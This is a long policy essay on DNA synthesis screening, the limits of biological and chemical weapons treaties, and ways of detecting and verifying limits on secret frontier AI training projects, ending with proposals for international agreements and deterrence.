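Screening DNA orders is most valuable if someone who gets the DNA could complete the remaining steps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far people with almost no laboratory experience could get, and whether AI would help them. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

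The participants worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group of 76 had internet access but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Evaluators judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having the materials was therefore far from enough for most novices.

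AI seems to have helped with smaller steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

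So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, reports only some confidence that the effect was not large.

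The failures had more than one cause. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the hands-on work demonstrated. But the models also made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026.

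The trial also could not directly compare skill and materials as obstacles, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. Participants did not have to buy anything, set up equipment or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all three, so the trial probably understates how hard the whole job is for a novice.

For now, lack of skill probably stops more people than lack of DNA does. But a trained biologist already has the skill, so a supplier's refusal may be the more serious obstacle for them. If AI gives more people the skill, screening will have to stop more of them. Passing laws and replacing old machines takes years, so waiting to act until most novices succeed in a trial would be a mistake.

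### The Biological Weapons Convention

DNA suppliers can do little to keep dangerous pathogens from governments, which have their own laboratories and collections. Since 1975, the main restraint on them has been the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later ban on chemical weapons, the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

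The Soviet Union was one of those five and one of the treaty's three depositary governments. It began expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that made medicines and vaccines as a cover. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site and could not prove it. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

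So the treaty did not stop a determined state from cheating, or even reveal the cheating. Inspectors might not have found the programme either, since biological work is easier to hide than the nuclear work that IAEA inspectors missed in Iraq. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a tiny sample. The United States gave similar reasons when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001, and added that visits could expose companies' secrets.

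Some countries gave up biological weapons without inspections. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. Like Sweden with nuclear weapons, it had decided it was better off without them, so it kept its promise without being checked. But other governments could not tell such a promise from the Soviet Union's false one.

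### DNA compared with chips

Chip controls are mainly meant to delay a rival state, while DNA synthesis screening is meant to stop individuals and small groups. Individuals and small groups are much easier targets in one respect, because they usually have to buy DNA from someone and the police can investigate a suspicious buyer, whereas a state can build its own DNA industry.

Synthetic DNA is much harder to guard than AI chips. When scientists made the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, it cost $300,000, and IFP estimates that the material would now cost less than $1,000. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000, and a frontier training run needs thousands of such servers. A small leak of DNA, like one of enriched uranium, matters far more than a small leak of chips, because a single order could be enough for someone with the necessary skill. DNA also has more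 suppliers, with 200 companies selling gene-length DNA and only a few supplying the chips.

A DNA supplier can learn more about a buyer's purpose from an order than a chip seller can. The same chips can train a model to find drugs or to break into computers, and the seller can't tell which the buyer intends. A DNA supplier can recognise many dangerous sequences before making them, so it can refuse a few orders and fill the rest without much delay. Chip controls have to deny powerful hardware to whole countries, including customers who would have used it harmlessly.

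Screening also leaves other routes open because, as Gronvall notes, there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural outbreaks. IFP likewise sees screening as a way to gain time until better defences exist.

Gaining that time may be worthwhile even if the danger is uncertain. IFP cites an estimate by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits are harder because they depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and there has never been such a pandemic.

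## Could a secret AI project be detected?

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind institutes that also made ordinary medicines. A project to train a frontier model would be harder to hide, at least for now, because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Smaller projects are much harder to find, and the true purpose of a large site is much harder to determine if its owner doesn't let outsiders in.

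### Physical signs

In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. That is about as much as 250,000 American homes use. A data centre that size needs an enormous building with rows of cooling units, and either a connection to high-voltage lines or a power station beside it. Commercial satellite images can show individual cooling units on a roof, and construction takes months or years, so satellites can photograph the site many times.

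Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which infrared cameras can detect. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group, had Colossus photographed from the air with a thermal camera. The group counted 33 hot gas turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15.

A cluster of 750 chips needs only about 1.1 megawatts, as much as an ordinary commercial building, and looks like one from above. The new US rule on remote access begins to apply at roughly this size. The table assumes every chip is an H100 and uses Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 would have taken a single H100 about 28,000 years.

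| Chips | Power | Time to train a model of Grok 4's size | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 kilowatts, like a fast home charger for an electric car | 3,500 years | Almost nothing |
| 750 | 1.1 megawatts | 37 years | The seller's records, and little else |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts, like a large factory | 2.8 years | A big grid connection and cooling units, if they know where to look |
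| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | A little over 100 days | Construction, power lines, heat, and chip orders worth billions of dollars |

A government can ask its own power companies which customers use the most electricity, but abroad it has to estimate this from substations and cooling equipment. Power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such monitoring. Software using cloud providers' more detailed data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training.

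Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages, bank records and informers. American, British and French agencies discovered the enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow, and their governments exposed it in 2009, before it started running. But the United States and Britain went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A search for hidden data centres could miss a real one or report one that does not exist.

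### How much compute would inspectors need to find?

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before a state could turn it into a weapon. An agreement on AI would need a similar quantity and a similar deadline. The quantity could be the compute needed to train a forbidden model, and the deadline would then depend on how many chips the project had:

time to train = chip-years needed ÷ number of chips

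Training a forbidden model with as much compute as Grok 4 would take about three months on 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would have that long to detect the project once training began. They would probably have longer, because they could notice the site being built. The IAEA also aims for three months when detecting the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel.

Detecting a secret AI project too late would be worse than detecting a hidden stock of uranium too late. Inspectors can still seal or remove the uranium, but the developer may already have copied a finished model.

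Better algorithms also make secret projects harder to detect, because they reduce the number of chips needed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about 3.3 years, 750 chips will be able to train a model as capable as today's Grok 4 within a year. If it falls tenfold a year, this will be possible in 1.6 years. If an agreement never lowered its compute threshold, inspectors would soon be looking only for the largest projects, which are the easiest to detect.

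As far as I know, no government has proposed an official quantity of this kind. The right number depends on which abilities governments fear and how much compute those abilities require, and nobody can yet predict that compute reliably.

### Counting and locating chips

If satellites and spies can't find every cluster, inspectors can track chips from the factory onward. A chip registry would give each advanced chip an ID when it is made and record every change of owner until it is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes adding customer checks and a documented chain of custody. Registration could start at a small number of factories, since fewer than two dozen made chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, according to Ansari.

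The accounts would work like the IAEA's, but nobody knows how many chips there are to start with. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. Epoch AI's figures also imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even a count accurate to within 1% could miss 220,000. A registry that covered only American designs would also miss the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship in 2026.

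Inspectors can use a location check to find out whether a registered chip is still in the right country. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of it and cannot be in Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

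Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also can't identify who is renting the chip.

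### Records kept by the hardware

To learn how a chip has been used, inspectors would need records that its owner can't falsify. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia made those counters to help engineers find faults, not to provide evidence to governments. In one proposed design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would meter its use and stop it when its allowance ran out, until the owner obtained a new digital licence. The circuits would use less than 1% of the chip's transistors.

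Other researchers want to check the training run itself. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would choose one interval, repeat that part of the training and see whether it produced the next saved copy, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. Because the developer would not want to hand over its weights, under one proposal both sides would run the check on a cluster that both trust.

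Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each one is to use. These are some of them:

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' records, rough monitoring of power use, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Roughly at the prototype stage, needing engineering but no new science | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
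| Needs research, with no working prototype | Meters that resist tampering, proof of what a training run did, off-switches inside chips |
| An idea | Training runs that can start only after several governments have signed digitally |

Eight of the 20 mechanisms are usable now in at least some form. Ansari's main worry is that a treaty between rivals would rely most on the least developed mechanisms. On-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari expects governments' leverage over chip manufacturing to weaken sometime between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips. If so, the meters might arrive just as governments lose the ability to require them.

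These ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have admitted. I also think the gap matters less for the largest sites than Ansari suggests. Inspectors can already visit a known data centre, count its chips and read its electricity meter. They need the new hardware mainly to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips.

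### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can show whether an exported advanced American chip has gone to China or another forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last of the lawmakers involved to agree to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

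The law's effect would depend heavily on how Commerce used it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between several mechanisms, including timed signals from the chip and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes the good point that inspections need to come at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards. The committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets Commerce waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

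In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

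On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's two newest generations of chip can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine.

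Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure. It is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Nvidia has given no deadline for neoclouds to comply. It also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

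Nvidia opposes going further and letting anyone switch a chip off remotely. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

If Nvidia enforces the requirement, large-scale smuggling could become easier to notice. A company like Megaspeed, where Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer processors than expected, would have to account for its chips continuously instead of only during visits. But the software cannot find chips that smugglers have already moved, and it does not cover Chinese chips. The Chip Security Act has the same limits, so both are better suited to catching a dishonest reseller than to finding a state's secret project.

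### How chemical inspectors deal with a civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the best precedent for inspecting a large commercial industry. Chemical plants, like data centres, mostly do harmless work, and their owners have secrets to protect. The treaty has 193 members, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

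Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare chemical sites depending on which chemicals the sites make and in what quantities. The rules are strictest for substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, which a country may make only in tiny amounts for purposes such as research or testing protective equipment. They are looser for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. For example, a plant must declare phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. For most other organic chemicals, the threshold is 200 tonnes. An AI agreement could work the same way, with close monitoring of the largest clusters, simple declarations for medium ones and no requirements for a university with a few dozen chips.

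The OPCW inspects around 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 that are open to inspection. It chooses plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals according to risk, and picks many of the others by a weighted random draw, with a limit on how many it can visit in one country. Companies get between two and five days' notice. At this rate, inspectors visit the average site about once every twenty years. A developer could train a forbidden model in a data centre in three months, so AI inspectors would need to visit large clusters much more often or stay there permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants since 1978.

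Chemical inspections are possible despite trade secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, a company can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the inspection, provided it satisfies the inspectors in some other way. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to compare it only with a library of relevant chemicals, so they learn whether there is a match but not what else the plant makes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests something similar for AI: a program would read a developer's code and report only apparent violations. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the program had checked all the code and that its results were correct.

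The Chemical Weapons Convention has failed where governments hid weapons they did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. A few months later, attackers used a nerve agent of Soviet origin against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

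Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. This gives chemical inspectors a stronger right to look for hidden sites than the IAEA usually has, but it has achieved little because governments have been unwilling to use it. None has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even over Syria.

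### Small experiments and research on algorithms

A secret project might look for better algorithms instead of training a large model. Those algorithms would later let someone train a dangerous model with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these innovations using computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

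Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger clusters. The paper suggests that inspectors at those clusters check the training code for undeclared methods. These checks would not catch the original research, but they could stop a secret laboratory from using its discovery on the world's largest clusters. Inspectors who could test a developer's models would also have reason for suspicion if the models improved without extra compute.

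The paper lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. It ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects, followed by intelligence gathering. That fits the history of nuclear and biological weapons, where insiders exposed Taiwan's nuclear programme and the scale of the Soviet biological one. The paper proposes anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

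Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, by the paper's rough estimate, and agencies can watch them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. If a group of well-known AI researchers all stopped publishing and changed jobs, that might attract attention in the same way, though companies already keep much of their research secret.

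The paper's low-confidence guess is that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Companies and investors would mostly obey the law, and the main exception would be a state's own secret programme. The paper acknowledges that the same measures could also help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate research. Rewards for whistleblowers carry much less of that risk than monitoring software on researchers' computers.

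This approach depends on secret projects needing people who might talk. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a project could need fewer scientists, leaving compute as the main thing to detect. According to the paper, secret data centres are the hardest problem for verification and will probably matter more as research becomes automated.

### Military sites

Inspectors may know where a military computing site is and still be unable to learn what it does. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 chips and draws about 30 megawatts. Its chips are about as fast as H100s at the calculations used in AI, so in theory it could train a model of Grok 4's size in about eight months. But the United States uses it to simulate nuclear weapons and is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the code that runs on it.

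States can also delay inspections until they are much less useful. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base where it suspected past nuclear weapons work, but it did not get inside until September 2015. In that time, a secret AI project could complete more than ten training runs in a row.

Governments could agree to let each country keep a fixed number of chips uninspected, small enough that a forbidden training run on them would take many years. If training a model of Grok 4's size had to take at least ten years, that number would be 2,800 H100s. El Capitan, a supercomputer the United States uses for nuclear weapons work, alone has about 16 times as many chips, so the country would have to open part of its nuclear weapons computing to inspection or persuade its rivals to accept a much higher chip limit.

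## What would make states keep to limits on AI?

A government that catches a rival breaking an AI agreement still has to make the rival stop. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, but it tested a nuclear bomb 14 years later. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes because they depended on American support. Shared benefits, sanctions, threats of force and a norm against nuclear weapons also restrained nuclear programmes. To enforce limits on AI, someone would have to be able and willing to use the same means.

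### Who could apply the pressure?

The United States persuaded allies to go without nuclear weapons by promising to defend them. An ally might likewise go without its own frontier model if it could count on using an American one. Only the United States, and perhaps China, could promise such access today, and a country that did would lose the freedom to cut allies off. Washington used that freedom in June 2026, when its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also shut out allied defenders. Such a guarantee can't restrain China, because China would want protection from the United States itself.

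Benefits are easier to share in AI than they were in nuclear power. The research reactor that Canada built for Taiwan could make plutonium regardless of what Taiwan later promised. A state that uses a frontier model through the developer's servers never receives the weights, and it loses access if it breaks the agreement. Selling chips is closer to selling a reactor, because the buyer can use them to train whatever models it likes.

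Sanctions on chips require the cooperation of the United States and the few other governments that host key suppliers. In Miller's nuclear study, sanctions did not halt programmes already under way, and China's AI industry is well under way. China can also retaliate by withholding exports, whereas North Korea had nothing comparable to withhold. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November. Its commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against the new rule on remote access.

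Enforcing limits on AI by force would be far more dangerous than it was in the nuclear cases. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

A norm requires the fewest resources but probably takes the longest to form. Robichaud traces the nuclear norm to horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that AI may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI and find it helpful. A norm would therefore have to condemn something narrower than AI itself, such as weapons that choose their own targets.

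### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals might still agree to limits without outside pressure, because an arms race costs both of them a great deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they so seldom do. (Coe is the reviewer of Miller's book who thinks the superpowers colluded to stop other states from getting the bomb.)

Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states reject arms limits, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons, however, also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. If they have to see a lot to rule out cheating, what they learn may help their own side win a war or an arms race.

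Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × loss ≥ λ × gain − cost

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, since everyone finds out about a weapon that works. The loss is whatever the other side was giving in return for compliance.

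Suppose that λ is 10%, the loss is 10, the gain is 50 and the cost of trying is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the gain were 100, it would have to catch at least 89%. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the bargain. A deal is then possible when the gain is 50 but not when it is 100.

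Iraq is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons.

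Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

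The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed access to any missile site at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides later agreed on narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

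Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and other causes also affected each one. Easy monitoring did not keep the battleship treaties in force once Germany and Japan changed their policies in the 1930s. Still, the theory explains why the same governments, at the same time, could agree to limit ships but not planes.

### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses. They argue that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. AI meets both conditions.

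Like a limit on battleships, a cap on the total computing power in a country's large data centres would hardly need inspectors, because satellites can show the buildings going up. The drawback is that the cap would also hurt ordinary businesses. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check, but the civilian economy would have lost the use of the vehicles.

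A limit on what data centres compute would spare most businesses, but permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips, so inspectors would have to get close to model weights, training methods and customers' data. This is riskier than letting them see a missile factory, because an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, not just a design that still had to be built. Even a page of notes on a training method could save the inspectors' own country months of work.

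Companies own most large data centres and use them mainly for paying customers, so inspecting them would probably expose fewer military secrets than inspecting an army base. Negotiators could also copy the missile sensor's approach with a program that checks code and reports only violations, if both sides trusted it. An independent agency could run the checks, though a government may not trust it to keep secrets, given what happened in Iraq.

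Without inspections, outsiders can also find out more about data centres in the United States than in China, which is much more closed. American journalists, courts and campaigners reveal details such as the number of gas turbines at Colossus. The United States would therefore want more inspections than China would, just as it wanted more than the Soviet Union did.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons, the United States offered to give up its own. A State Department report that March had proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

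Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He left mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would have given up its bombs only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then stopped.

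Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, the Security Council veto would stay, and each state would punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, but a better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it would have failed even without some of the obstacles it faced. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for many years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry, so most saw little need to compromise. The Soviet Union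 tested a bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

The same dispute over which step comes first could arise with AI. If the United States proposed freezing the size of training runs and sending inspectors to Chinese data centres, China would see the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China might ask for an end to chip controls first, and the United States would then lose its main source of leverage before it had inspected any data centres.

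Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies rather than governments develop most AI, and no country has a monopoly. American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A short lead is less worth protecting, so it could make the leader more willing to bargain. It could also persuade the leader that it can't stop even briefly, which is closer to what American officials say now.

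### An inspection agency with control over chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), which appeared online in July 2025, proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier developers, monitor compliance and help other countries benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that met the agency's standards.

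States' incentive to comply would be continued access to chips. A state that broke the rules could keep the chips it had, but those chips would be outdated within a few years. Belfield notes that many steps in making chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers. The scheme could also start small. Reports from six companies would be enough for a first chip registry, and the IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

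The agreement's main weakness is that China would probably not join. Belfield expects this because of general hostility, Chinese anger about export controls and Western fear of espionage. The agreement would then bind America's friends but not its closest competitor. Belfield replies that existing controls already keep the best chips from China, whereas under the agreement China could at least get them by accepting verification.

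That reply is weaker because China is not eager to buy. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get a licence for, because China is trying to build its own. The scheme looks more promising for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and have no substitute. Belfield admits that these countries may resent a system in which a few suppliers decide who qualifies.

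### A treaty against superintelligence

The nonprofit MIRI wants governments to stop well before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building it with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

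The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It would also move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden cluster could not break it quickly.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) concedes that inspectors would have serious difficulty telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. This is the same problem as with aircraft. The low limit partly solves it, because inspectors can count chips and measure training runs without judging what each one is for. But the limit doesn't solve it for research, where a few chips and a good idea may be enough.

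No government that hosts a frontier developer has shown any wish to sign such a treaty, and those developers would lose much of their future business under it. MIRI's best reply may be that in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, the United States proposed placing its most powerful weapon under international ownership, which few people would have expected before the bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that extreme proposals can become official policy after a shock, but that the support often proves shallow, as it did then.

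### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying, go on to cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. They expect this threat to stop any state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

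Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the dangerous system exists. It would have to judge from intelligence reports when a rival's project was about to give a decisive advantage, which is hard because AI improves gradually and nobody knows where that point lies. The United States and Britain misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2003 with far more evidence, and a mistake about AI could start a war between nuclear powers.

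Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and should therefore make the threat more predictable. States could explain in advance what would provoke them, use milder measures first and build data centres away from cities. This advice is sensible for large sites, which are easy to find and hard to defend, but much less useful against a project spread over many small ones.

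Planning for sabotage could also make states refuse inspection. If a state expects its rivals to attack data centres, it will suspect inspectors of identifying targets. Coe and Vaynman thought that the 2015 agreement kept inspectors out of Iranian military bases for this reason. Iran did admit them to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and both were attacked in 2025. The plants' locations were public, so the inspections may have made no difference, but other governments will remember that Iran admitted inspectors and the plants were later attacked.

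### Washington and Beijing

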